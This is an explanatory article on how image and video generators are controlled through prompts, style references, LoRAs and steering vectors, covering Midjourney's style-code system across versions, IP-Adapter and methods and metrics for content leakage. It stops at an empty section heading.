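# Style references and steering vectors in image and video models, and how far demonstrations match released products

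## How image and video generators work and where control enters

Image and video generators are neural networks that produce a picture or clip from a request, usually a written prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1, Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora. Words describe the look of a picture only roughly, so developers and researchers have added other ways to control the generation process. A style reference is an image or code that a user supplies so that the output takes on its look (colour, medium, texture, lighting) but not its subject. A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone with access to the network's internals adds to its intermediate results during generation. This changes the output but not the weights, which are the numbers set during training.

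### From noise to image

Most of these systems are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. To train one, developers mix real images with random noise and teach a network to undo the mixing. In flow matching the mixture is a simple blend, which *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) writes as

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is the clean image, ε is pure noise of the same size, and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.25 the blend is three quarters image and one quarter noise. The network learns to predict the velocity, ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Older diffusion models blend the two in different proportions and usually predict the noise.

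Generation runs the other way. The system draws pure noise, computes a velocity, takes a small step against it and repeats. In the notation of *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), each step is

x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} − t_i) · v

and because t falls from 1 to 0, the bracket is negative. With a perfect prediction one step would be enough, since ε − (ε − x) = x. But pure noise is compatible with countless images, and the prediction points towards their average. Each step narrows the possibilities a little. The number of steps varies a great deal: Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used 250 for their measurements, while Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ran a fast version of FLUX.1 with four steps and with only one.

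A random number generator produces the starting noise, and a number called the seed determines its output. Two runs with the same seed, prompt, model and settings should give the same picture. Researchers use this to isolate the effect of a change. Butt and colleagues generated people with straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair from one seed, changing only that phrase in the prompt, so much of the layout, identity and background stayed the same. If before-and-after images come from different seeds, some of the difference between them comes from the noise.

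Most generators carry out these steps on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that expands it again. Their diffusion model works entirely on the latent, and the decoder turns the finished latent into an image in a single pass. In Peebles and Xie's setup, an image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour channels becomes a latent of 32 × 32 × 4, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

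The prompt enters through another network, the text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The design that Rombach and colleagues introduced passes these to the image by cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the latent has a query (a row of Q), and each piece of text has a key and a value (rows of K and V). The queries and keys have length d. QKᵀ contains a score for how well each position matches each piece of text. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position gets an average of the values, weighted accordingly. *A-STAR* (2023) shows that, for a prompt with a cat and a bird, the weights for each animal's word are concentrated where that animal appears. A word like "watercolour" doesn't belong to one part of the picture and has to affect all of it.

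Generators usually amplify the prompt as well, by a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, ε(c), and one with an empty prompt, ε(∅), and the system combines them:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and at s = 4 it moves four times as far from the prediction without the prompt, in the same direction. The network can make both predictions because it was trained with the prompt randomly removed from some examples. Raising the scale tends to make images match the prompt more closely but vary less. Many steering vectors come from a similar subtraction between the network's internal activations with and without a concept, instead of between its outputs.

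### U-Nets, transformers and video

The network that makes these predictions has had two main designs, the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. A U-Net shrinks the latent through successive layers to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it again, mostly by combining neighbouring positions. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, cross-attention layers feed in the text at three levels of resolution, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). U-Nets dominated until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025). Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use U-Nets, while Stable Diffusion 3 and Sora use diffusion transformers.

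Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats pieces of text. A latent I positions wide, cut into patches p wide, gives (I/p)² tokens, so a 32-wide latent with 2-wide patches gives 256. Each token can draw on every other token from the first layer. Peebles and Xie found that their largest model beat earlier U-Net diffusion models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that the U-Net's built-in bias towards local structure was not crucial. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes later transformers that replaced cross-attention with joint attention, in which text and image tokens all attend to one another.

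The change from U-Nets to transformers affects how researchers choose where to intervene. A U-Net has an obvious narrow point, the bottleneck. FLUX.1 has 57 transformer blocks in a row, and each handles 4,096 patches for a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, with 3,072 numbers per patch. Butt and colleagues had to measure which block mattered most for the attributes they studied, partly by swapping activations (the vectors a layer computes during generation) between runs, before choosing block 18.

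*Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) represents a video clip as a stack of frames, with dimensions for frame number, height, width and colour. A video transformer has tokens within and across frames, and attention between them helps an elephant look like the same animal in frames 1 and 60. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 4,096 tokens a frame would require 491,520 tokens, so video models usually compress time as well as space. Style is also harder to control in video than in a still image, because the look has to stay consistent while everything else moves.

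### Four places to control one picture

The first place to exert control is the text prompt, which any customer can change. A user who wants "an elephant in a watercolour style" might add "loose wet washes on rough paper, muted greys", and the text encoder will encode the extra words too. But even a careful description loses some of the style. In *MegaStyle*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model describe the style of a reference picture in words and another generate new pictures from that description. The new pictures looked similar to the original, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some stylistic detail is lost and that the descriptions of texture, brushwork and medium can be vague.

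Instead of describing a style in words, the user can supply an image in that style, such as an actual watercolour. An encoder turns the image into vectors, which the generator uses alongside the text. Many methods use an image encoder and extra attention layers for this. Gao and colleagues use a more direct method with FLUX. They pass the reference through the model's own autoencoder, split the result into tokens, and put those in the same sequence as the text tokens and the noisy image tokens. Any customer can use a style reference if the product offers an upload button or accepts a style code. Otherwise, the user needs the model's weights and some software.

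The usual failure is content leakage, where objects or layout from the reference appear in the output. If the watercolour shows a harbour, the picture of the elephant may include a boat. Gao and colleagues trace the problem to training that uses the same picture as both reference and target, so the model doesn't have to separate style from subject. To fix this, they used a set of 1.4 million generated images to make training pairs that share a style but differ in content.

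A third option is to train a small add-on to the weights. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps an existing weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. For a square matrix 3,072 wide and a LoRA of rank 16, the correction has 98,304 numbers, roughly one per cent of the 9.4 million or so in W. With a LoRA trained on a few pictures in one style, a model can produce new pictures in that style (*DiffSim*, 2024). The user who wants watercolour elephants would collect watercolours, train a LoRA on them, and load it whenever the style is needed. This requires access to the model's weights, unless a company that hosts the model offers training as a service.

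Finally, someone can change the activations while the picture is forming. The basic operation is

x′ = x + αv

where x is an activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The prompt might say only "an elephant", with a "watercolour" vector supplying the rest, and turning α up or down should in principle give more or less watercolour. An ordinary customer cannot do this through a company's website or programming interface, because neither exposes the activations. It takes the weights and code that can reach inside the running model, or else a developer who has built a slider on top.

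### Directions inside a network: the history

Steering along an internal direction predates today's generators. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) credits two works from 2016, by Larsen and by White, with the best-known early example, in which shifting an image generator's internal vector along one direction made faces smile. According to Butt and colleagues, Kwon and co-workers found something similar in diffusion models in 2023, where scaling a single vector at the U-Net's bottleneck gradually changed an attribute of the image. Meanwhile, language-model researchers were subtracting the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love", and adding the difference during generation. With a vector for weddings, the small model GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Image researchers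 later adopted this technique. Butt and colleagues have since raised some doubt about steering in a straight line, because they found that the activations for intermediate states, such as wavy hair between straight and coily, lie well off the line between the two extremes.

### Scores for text and for style

To say whether any of these controls worked, researchers need a measure, and two scores recur in the literature. The CLIP score comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it as

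2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the text vector, v is the image vector, and the cosine measures how closely they point the same way. The factor of 2.5 is there because the raw cosines they saw ran only from about 0 to 0.4. They built the score to judge captions, and image researchers turned it round to judge pictures. Not everyone uses the same scaling or the same version of CLIP, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) computes one CLIP score against the content prompt and another against the style prompt, which at least keeps the elephant apart from the watercolour.

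CLIP's main weakness as a measure of style is that it responds mostly to subject matter, most clearly when researchers compare two images by their CLIP vectors. *CleanStyle* (2026) reports that outputs could get high style scores even when they had copied objects, such as wheat fields, from the reference. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that when CLIP compares an image with a text prompt, it gives lower scores to images with more visual detail than the prompt mentions. This is a problem for a style made of washes and paper grain. In their test, CLIP scored the richer of two images higher only 52.8% of the time, barely above chance, although their dataset ranked the richer image first by design.

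The CSD score (for Contrastive Style Descriptors) is meant to measure style directly. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) further trained CLIP's image encoder on 511,921 images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. Training pulled together the vectors of images that shared a tag and pushed others apart. It also made the network ignore flips and rotations, but not changes of colour or blur, which alter style. The score is the cosine between two images' vectors. In a collection of paintings by 1,119 artists, a painting's nearest match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, against 59.4% for CLIP.

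That gain is real but modest, and it depends on treating "style" as roughly "who painted it". A bigger problem is that the same CSD score can mean different things for different artists. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, computed the scores among 1,799 works by 91 artists. For 23 of the artists, some other artist's works typically scored closer to theirs than their own works did to one another. When Frochte resampled the works, the overall count stayed at about 22, but only two of the 23 cases held up individually. Two paintings by Delacroix typically scored 0.37, a Delacroix and a Goya 0.46, and two works by Goya 0.78. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent for an imitation of Delacroix but poor for one of Goya. CSD is safer for ranking several outputs against the same reference than as an absolute grade.

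Newer encoders may do better. On a test by Gao and colleagues, the nearest image had the right style 9% of the time with CLIP, 46% with CSD and 87% with their own encoder. But they generated the test images with the same model that made their training data, and on 275 real artworks the gap was smaller, with CSD at 70% and their encoder at 85%. Even with a better encoder, a generator can still score well by copying. In their comparison of generators, the method with the highest style score, 85.6, largely reproduced the reference image, and people much preferred the style of outputs from a method that scored 76.2.

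### Demonstrations and deployed systems

Scores usually appear next to pictures, and how much a picture proves depends on why someone made it. A research demonstration is meant to show that a method can produce an effect under stated conditions, but the images in the paper may be the best ones. Peebles and Xie label their opening figure "selected samples", while they computed their main quality measure from 50,000 generated images. The figure shows what the model can produce, but judging its usual output requires the measure.

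A promotional demonstration is meant to make a product or technique look attractive. Its makers can choose the prompts, discard most of the outputs and edit the rest, and they may not say so. Even when a demonstration is genuine, customers may learn little from it about how many attempts a good result took.

A deployed system is everything between the customer's request and the returned output, including any prompt rewriting, the model version, the filters and the post-processing. A researcher who steers FLUX.1 on a private machine controls all of this, but a customer who types "an elephant in a watercolour style" into a hosted product controls only the words and whatever options the company provides, and may not know whether the model received those words unchanged.

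## Midjourney's style references as the company documents them

Customers use Midjourney through its website or Discord, a chat service. The company keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot train a LoRA on the model or add a steering vector to its activations. They can still use style references, which work with version 6 of the model (V6), released in December 2023, and with every main version since. Midjourney publishes detailed instructions for the feature but very little about how it works.

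### What the customer supplies

The simplest style reference is an image. Midjourney's *Style Reference*, the main help page for the feature, describes two ways to supply one. On Discord, a customer writes a prompt such as "a cat", then adds `--sref` and the web address of an image, such as a pencil drawing. On the website, the customer can drag the image into a box.

A style reference works only with a text prompt. Midjourney advises customers to describe the picture they want ("detailed portrait of a dog") rather than give instructions about the reference ("the look of this image but a dog"). It also suggests leaving out style words that conflict with the reference, and adding words that match it if the style is hard to achieve. Matching words make example images harder to interpret. If the reference is a pencil drawing and the prompt contains "pencil sketch", the reference may have contributed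 very little to a sketchy result.

A customer can supply a number instead of an image, as in `a cat --sref 762351716`. The number is a style code for a look in what Midjourney calls its internal style library. If the customer types `--sref random`, Midjourney picks a style and replaces the word "random" with its code, so the customer can use it again. Rerunning the job keeps the same code, but a prompt set to repeat several times uses a new code for each repetition. Customers cannot convert an uploaded image into a code.

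In April 2024, an earlier edition of Midjourney's *Style Reference* called style codes "style reference seeds". The name is confusing because a style code is separate from the ordinary seed for the starting noise, and a customer can set both in one prompt.

The style weight, `--sw`, controls how strongly the reference affects the image. It runs from 0 to 1000, with a default of 100. Midjourney gives no unit, so a customer can't tell whether 200 means twice as much style as 100. Midjourney also notes that in V7 the weight may affect style codes more than image references.

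Customers can also mix references, using several images, several codes or some of each, although in April 2024 mixtures could not yet include codes. On Discord they can weight the images individually. For example, `--sref URL1::2 URL2::1 URL3::1` gives the first image twice the weight of each of the others.

### Finding a style or making one

The Style Explorer is a gallery of codes where customers can browse random or popular ones, search for a word such as "anime", or look for codes similar to one they like. The search is approximate, and Midjourney says only that it "will try" to find matching styles.

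The Style Creator makes new codes. It shows the customer a grid of sample images, and the customer clicks on those closest to the style they want. The system uses both the chosen and the rejected images to select the next samples, and occasionally it renders the customer's prompt with a new code as a preview. Midjourney says that most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds and that changes after round 15 are subtle. The prompt affects the previews but does not guide the search for a style. Midjourney recommends a simple prompt because a complex one blends its details into the preview, and the same code may look different with another prompt later.

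If the starting prompt already contains a code, Style Creator adds the new code to it and keeps both active. Someone who copies only the new code will not reproduce the look in the preview.

A moodboard is a set of images that a customer collects to define a look. Customers apply it with `--p`, which also applies a personalisation profile (a record of their taste, built from their ratings of images). When Midjourney announced a new style system in June 2025, in *Style references for V7*, it also promised better accuracy for all moodboards, so moodboards and style references seem to share some technology. However, customers cannot use `--sw` to adjust a moodboard's strength as they can with a style reference.

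### Why a code is not a portable style

Midjourney has several algorithms, called style versions, for interpreting a style reference. Users choose between them with the parameter `--sv`, which is separate from `--v`, the parameter that sets the image model. V6 has four style versions, two of which Midjourney calls more "vibey". V7 has six for images, but only versions 4 and 6 accept style reference codes. The blogger geekycuriosity reports in *Complete comparison guide for all Midjourney Style Reference versions* that the other four return an error message when given a code. For V7, Midjourney explains only that style version 6 is the default and that style version 4 is the system it used before 16 June 2025.

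Midjourney used the style code 762351716 as an example in April 2024, when `a cat --sref 762351716` ran on V6. V7 came out on 3 April 2025, and existing references still worked in it, according to Notebookcheck's *New Midjourney V7 update brings faster rendering, more realism* (2025). In June, Midjourney replaced V7's style system, so the same prompt ran on a different algorithm and could produce a different look. Midjourney told customers to add `--sv 4` or return to V6 to get the old look back. Some people evidently missed the announcement, since a video from that August is titled *Your SREF Codes Are Broken In Midjourney V7* (2025).

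Crosley describes a code as a pointer into the style system that created it in *Midjourney Sref Codes Are Version-Bound*, a guide for people who collect codes. The code is therefore only useful while that system stays the same. Crosley sensibly recommends saving images as well as codes, because any version can interpret an image afresh. The result may still differ, because Midjourney says that each style version interprets and applies references in its own way. Crosley also matches `--sv 6` to codes from V6.1, which conflicts with Midjourney's advice to use `--sv 4` for codes from before the June 2025 change.

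### Version 8 and the "99% identical" seed

V8 changed the style system again. When Midjourney opened a test version on 17 March 2026, it promised in *V8 Alpha* that V7 style references would still work. Jobs that used them took four times as long and cost four times as much as regular jobs. Later that month the company made a new style version the default. Midjourney's *Relax mode for V8 Alpha* describes the new version as "less accurate" but four times faster and cheaper, and says the old one is still available as `--sv 6`. The company's guides and moderators disagreed about which was better, while its founder, David Holz, found the new one more "fun". The announcement does not number the new version, but Crosley and Cooper, in *Midjourney V8 is live on alpha*, both call it `--sv 7`.

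Companies rarely admit that a new default is less accurate. The episode also shows that cost and speed affect which algorithm customers get. An honest demonstration made in V7 could still show a closer match to the reference than the V8 test version produced by default a year later.

V8.1 reached the main website on 30 April 2026. When it later became the default model, Midjourney told customers that style references "remain consistent between V7 and V8.1", but didn't show a comparison. During testing, Midjourney had warned that its V8 models would change, "Perhaps without notice!"

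The next model, V8.2, changed aesthetics, image quality and personalisation, but Midjourney's *Version 8.2* does not mention style references. A code could still look different in V8.2, because the model that renders the style now has different aesthetics. According to Midjourney's *Edit Model*, customers can also use style references with a newer tool that edits images from written instructions. The company's partner site, niji・journey, presented the newest release in the family, an anime model, on 24 November in *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026).

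V8.1 also makes same-seed comparisons slightly less reliable. The feature chart in Midjourney's *Version* has a plain tick for seeds in V6 and V7, but adds "99% identical" for V8.1. According to Crosley, a later edition of the chart gives the same figure for V8.2. Midjourney does not explain what the percentage measures, but it most likely means that a rerun comes out almost, but not exactly, the same. This hardly matters when a reference turns a photograph into a watercolour, but someone comparing `--sw 100` with `--sw 120` could not attribute every small difference to the weight.

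### Does a reference copy objects?

Midjourney tells customers on its help page that a style reference "doesn't copy objects or people, just the overall style". Its announcements have been more cautious. In an early post, preserved on the bookmark page *Midjourney SREF Codes and prompt Library*, the company said that the second style version should be much better at not "leaking" things other than style into images. In June 2025 it described the new V7 system as much less likely to cause "subject leakage". These improvements would have been unnecessary if references never copied anything, so the help page statement is best read as a description of what the feature is for. Midjourney has published no leakage rate for any version in its documentation or announcements. It also did not explain whether the "less accurate" version of March 2026 captures style less well, leaks more, or both.

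User tests leave the question open. One of the earliest, *Midjourney v6 Consistent Style Feature (--sref)* (3 February 2024), used a sketchy illustration of two robots as the reference. The colours carried over to the new images, but the illustration style did not always carry over, so the tester reran one prompt with the word "illustration" added. Carrying over too little of the style is the opposite failure to leakage, and it fits Midjourney's advice about adding style words.

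The comparison by geekycuriosity covers all six V7 style versions, so it must date from after the June 2025 change. The tester took two illustrations and two photographs, had Midjourney describe each one, and used the description as the prompt and the image as the style reference. Only the value of `--sv` was meant to vary. The tester found the differences hard to judge by eye and gave the results to the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, which produced eight reports in all. According to these reports, version 2 changed the images most and version 5 gave everything a warm, vintage look. If they are right about version 5, a style version can add a look that isn't in the reference.

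The evidence for these patterns is thin. The example prompt does not fix the seed, and the tester never ran the same version several times to see how much its results vary. The chatbots' agreement on about 75 per cent of the patterns doesn't solve this, because both were given the same few images. The test also cannot detect leakage. The reference was a picture of goldfish and the prompt was for three goldfish in watercolour, so goldfish in the output could have come from either.

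A proper test would pair the goldfish with an unrelated prompt, such as "a lighthouse", generate many images and count how many contain fish. Outsiders would struggle to do this at scale, because Midjourney forbids customers from automating the service and, with rare exceptions, offers no API. The paper on CoTyle, an open system of numeric style codes, does compare it quantitatively with Midjourney.

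### What Midjourney has not disclosed

The company's documentation and release posts explain how to use style references, but they leave out most of what an engineer would need to rebuild the feature:

- the architecture of the image models
- the training data, both for the models and for the style system
- how the system encodes a reference image, and where the result enters the network
- how a number becomes a style
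- what `--sw` multiplies, if it multiplies anything.

Neither the documentation nor the release posts mention steering vectors, so the idea that style references use them is conjecture. If they did, a style code would identify the vector v in the formula x′ = x + αv, and `--sw` would set the strength α. But a weight from 0 to 1000 could equally well scale the output of extra attention layers that read an encoded image. In April 2024 Midjourney wrote that random styles came from "an abstract range that Midjourney knows how to generate", and in September 2026 it wrote of "exploring style space". Both phrases suggest that styles are points in some continuous space, but many designs have such a space, so the phrases don't establish which one Midjourney uses.

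Outsiders have been more specific. According to the Genesis Newsletter, there are 2³² codes (about 4.3 billion), and each gives the coordinates of a point in style space. The newsletter says an image works "exactly like" a code because Midjourney calculates coordinates from it. This would explain why customers can mix codes with images, and it would fit the rule against turning an upload into a code. If the system described a style with, for example, 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, a 32-bit code could not hold all 16,384 bits. The code could only pick out one of 4.3 billion preset points, and an uploaded image would almost always fall between them.

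However, images and codes cannot work in exactly the same way, at least in V7, where four of the six style versions accept images but not codes. The Style Creator doesn't fit the account well either. Its codes come from a high range of numbers, and altering one produces an error, according to Geeky Gadgets. If every number were a set of coordinates, an altered code should produce another style. The error suggests that Midjourney stores each of these styles when a customer creates it and looks it up by number.

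## IP-Adapter and how a reference image enters an open model

Midjourney keeps its mechanism private, but researchers have published several ways to feed a reference image into an open model. Many of them build on IP-Adapter (short for "image prompt adapter"), which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed as an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds about 22 million trainable parameters, compared with 860 million or more for the fully fine-tuned models they tested it against.

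### From a picture to four tokens

CLIP's image encoder first summarises the whole reference image as one vector. A small trained network then converts that vector into four tokens, each the same length as a text token. The encoder has 632 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *IP-Adapter Model Card*, and is much larger than the adapter, but Ye and colleagues used it without further training.

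The tokens then have to get into the U-Net. Ye and colleagues tried adding them to the list of text tokens and sending both through the existing cross-attention layers, but this gave worse images. They argue that those layers had learned to read text and lost some of what was specific to the picture. So they placed a second cross-attention beside each of the 16 existing ones and added the two outputs together:

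Z_new = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

- Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the existing text attention. The new attention uses the same queries.
- K′ and V′ are the keys and values computed from the four image tokens, using new weight matrices.
- λ is the scale, a number the user sets.
- Z_new is the combined output, which goes on to the rest of the network.

Training changes only the new weight matrices and the small network that makes the tokens.

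The output at each position is a long list of numbers. Suppose the text attention gives 2.0 for one of these numbers and the image attention gives 5.0. With λ = 0.4, the result is 2.0 + 0.4 × 5.0 = 4.0. With λ = 0, it is 2.0, and the model behaves as if the adapter were absent. With λ = 1, it is 7.0, most of which comes from the reference image.

Ye and colleagues trained the adapter on about 10 million captioned pictures, using each picture as its own reference. Gao and colleagues blame this practice for content leakage. Training this way rewards the adapter for passing on anything that helps rebuild the original picture, including its subject.

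The original evaluation had the same goal. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 photographs as references, generated four images from each, and scored the results against the photograph and its caption. An output based on a photograph of a harbour would need to show a harbour to score well. The scores were good, but they provide little evidence of whether the adapter can produce an elephant in the style of a harbour scene. For the side-by-side pictures, Ye and colleagues generated four samples with each method and showed the best one.

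### Why one scale cannot separate style from subject

CLIP's summary of a watercolour harbour describes both the watercolour style and the harbour, and so do the four tokens. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in the attention output controls the watercolour wash and another controls whether a boat appears. The image attention gives 5.0 for the wash and 3.0 for the boat. λ multiplies both, so the image attention adds 2.0 and 1.2 at λ = 0.4, and 4.0 and 2.4 at λ = 0.8, always in a ratio of 5 to 3.

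Real networks don't have such neatly labelled numbers, and later layers don't respond in proportion. A user may therefore find a setting where the wash is visible and the boat isn't, but the formula doesn't guarantee that one exists. The softmax makes this harder because its weights over the four image tokens add up to one, so every position in the picture receives a mixture of the reference, even where nothing in the reference is relevant.

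In *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran IP-Adapter at scales from 0.2 to 0.4. They saw more leakage as the scale rose, but some images at the lower scales had too little of the style. They show this in a grid of example images without scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

*InstantStyle* (Wang, Spinelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off and notes that some earlier papers ran IP-Adapter at one fixed scale, then criticised it for ignoring the prompt or leaking. Wang and colleagues found that a lower scale fixed most of those failures, although the right value differed between references and tuning did not always work. According to Hugging Face, the released IP-Adapter models include a "light" version that is more compatible with text prompts. That version shifts the balance between text and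 reference but does not separate style from subject.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure of leakage, used in *Only-Style* (2025), is the cosine between the CLIP vector of the generated image and that of a text naming the reference's subject, such as "a harbour". A higher value suggests more leakage, but there is no obvious threshold below which an image can be considered free of it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStyle*, solve this by subtracting the similarity to the subject that the user asked for:

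Δ = cos(output, reference's subject) − cos(output, prompt's subject)

They count an image as leaked if Δ is above zero. If an output scores 0.25 for "harbour" and 0.21 for "elephant", Δ is 0.04 and the image counts as leaked. If it scores 0.19 and 0.27, it passes, even if there is a small boat in the corner. The measure therefore detects when the reference's subject takes over the picture, but can miss stray objects.

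Yang and colleagues paired 24 references with ten prompts about unrelated subjects, a kind of test that the goldfish comparison of Midjourney's style versions lacked. IP-Adapter leaked content from the reference in every case, but they do not report the scale they used. In their main test, IP-Adapter scored 0.085 on text alignment, while most other methods scored above 0.22, so its outputs were probably following the reference and largely ignoring the prompt. A lower scale might have produced much better results.

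Some methods restyle an existing picture instead of generating one from a prompt, and for these Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define directional content leakage:

DCL = (g − c) · (s − c) / |s − c|²

Here c, s and g are vectors for the content picture, the style reference and the generated image. The image encoder DINO produces them from greyscale copies, so that colour matters less. Le and colleagues limit the result to between 0 and 1. A value of 0.2 means the output has moved a fifth of the way from the content picture towards the reference. A method that returned the content picture unchanged would get a perfect score of 0, so DCL is useful only alongside a measure of style.

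### Choosing where the reference enters

One fix is to keep the reference image out of most of the network. SDXL, the larger model that Wang and colleagues used, has 11 blocks with cross-attention. They tested the image tokens in different blocks and found one that mostly controlled style (colour, material and atmosphere) and another that mostly controlled layout. InstantStyle sends the image tokens only to the style block, so the prompt alone guides the other ten, and it leaves λ at 1.0 for every reference.

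Wang and colleagues published pictures, which they say they did not cherry-pick, but no scores. In a later test by Yang and colleagues with unrelated subjects, InstantStyle leaked content in 36.4% of cases, compared with 100% for IP-Adapter. Restricting the reference to one block also loses the shape when shape is part of the style, as in a round paper-cut. Adding the layout block recovers the shape but can bring back some of the content.

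Newer transformer models may allow a similar division. In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed the text of a different prompt into some of FLUX's 57 blocks. Switching the text in blocks 20 to 29 changed the object in all 100 test images and the style in none, while switching it in blocks 30 to 57 changed the style in 95% of images and the object in none. However, "style" here meant only a colour word in the prompt, which is much narrower than brushwork or medium. They also used the finding to train LoRAs, so it remains to be shown that a reference image fed into the later blocks would leak less.

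Dong and colleagues go further and vary the scale over time as well as between blocks. They found that a reference introduced early in generation mainly affects layout and colour, while one introduced near the end mainly affects texture and fine detail. In the middle it brings in both content and style. They therefore replace the single λ with a table of values, each the product of a number for the stage of generation and a number for the block:

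λ(stage, block) = λ_stage × λ_block

The stage values are 0.9, 2.0 and 5.0. The block values are 0.1 for the deep blocks, which carry layout and meaning, 0.4 for the intermediate blocks and 0.7 for the shallow ones. The effective scale is the product of the two, so it runs from 0.09 to 3.5 within a single image. Dong and colleagues also describe the reference's content in words and use that description as a negative signal in classifier-free guidance, which pushes the image away from that content.

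For the main comparison, they showed participants six results for each pair of style image and text, one from each method, and asked them to choose the best three. Their method received 29.2% of the score, compared with 8.4% for IP-Adapter and 10.7% for InstantStyle. If every choice counted equally, no method could get more than 33.3%, so 29.2% would mean that participants chose it in about 88% of comparisons. That is a strong result, but they do not report the number of participants. They also ran InstantStyle on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although Wang and colleagues had located their style block in SDXL. Participants judged style, text fidelity and leakage together, so the comparison has no separate score for text fidelity.

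### Taking the subject out of the reference

Another approach is to clean the reference before it enters the network. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the CLIP vector of a description of the content from the picture's vector. *Only-Style* writes this as

CLIP(image) − σ · CLIP(content text)

where σ sets how much to remove. In one example, removing "balloons, white cat" got rid of the balloons and white animals that had leaked into the output. The user has to name the content and adjust σ by hand, and *Only-Style* reports that the subtraction also weakens the match to the style.

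Trinh, Doi and Osanai (2025), in *SCAdapter*, replace the written description with a learned one. They took 10,000 photographs and paintings, produced versions of them in 15 styles, and trained a content extractor C on the result. The idea is that averaging the vectors for one scene in many styles should cancel out the styles and leave the scene. The style is what remains:

S(I) = CLIP(I) − C(I)

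The method restyles an existing picture, so a second image supplies the subject. Trinh and colleagues combined 20 photographs with 40 paintings to make 800 images, and scored them with ArtFID, for which lower is better:

ArtFID = (1 + LPIPS) × (1 + FID)

LPIPS measures how much an output differs from the content picture, and FID measures how much the outputs as a group differ from the style images. SCAdapter scored 0.4939 on LPIPS and 18.105 on FID, which give a combined score of 28.54, where lower is better. This is less than 1% better than the best rival, StyleID, which scored 28.80. InstantStyle scored 39.42. SCAdapter's lead over StyleID was larger for photographic changes such as snow or sunset, where its LPIPS was 0.30 compared with 0.38 for StyleID.

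SCAdapter also uses ControlNet, an add-on that holds the output to the layout of the content picture, so the subtraction is only part of the reason the subject is preserved. Trinh and colleagues tested whether the extracted style vectors formed separate groups for 12 styles. The score was 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly better than InstantStyle's 0.149, so the styles still overlapped heavily. The researchers did not measure text fidelity or leakage from the style reference.

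TRACE removes a set of directions instead of a single vector. Le and colleagues started with 3,500 pictures made by combining 350 subjects with 100 styles, and used 3,150 of them to fit a simple model of each CLIP vector z:

z = μ + a + b + e

The overall average is μ, the effect of the subject is a, the effect of the style is b, and the remainder is e. The method uses the subject effects to find the 128 main directions along which content varies. For a new reference, it calculates the part of the reference's vector that lies along those directions and subtracts 60% of that part.

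Removing 60% is a compromise between keeping style and reducing leakage. Le and colleagues tested different amounts on 195 combinations of subject and style, scoring both style and leakage on a scale of 100. With no removal, the CSD score for style was 53.0 and the leakage score was 34.1. Removing 60% lowered them to 34.9 and 21.6, and removing everything lowered them to 26.8 and 17.6. Style fell along with leakage each time, which suggests that the "content" directions also carry a good deal of style.

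Le and colleagues report that TRACE reduces leakage by 29.5% compared with the average of four other stylisation methods. Against the best of them, AttenST, the reduction is 16%, and AttenST scored higher than TRACE on style, at 42.9. TRACE starts from a partly noised copy of the content picture. When Le and colleagues raised the starting noise to the maximum, the leakage score doubled to 43.8, so much of the protection comes from the content picture. Someone with only a prompt and a style reference doesn't have that protection. TRACE, like SCAdapter, has no reported text-fidelity score.

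SafeStyle removes only the content directions that do not overlap with the style directions, to try to avoid losing style along with content. Yang and colleagues found that removing all content directions cut leakage from 27.9% to 0.8% but lowered style similarity from 0.485 to 0.445. Keeping the shared directions raised style similarity to 0.530 but left leakage at 16.7%. They reduced leakage to 0.8%, with style similarity at 0.474, by controlling the spatial detail at which the style enters and capping its influence. The cap limits the change to a fixed fraction of the size of the network's existing features. λ does not set such a limit, because it multiplies the image attention's output, however large.

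### The cost in text fidelity

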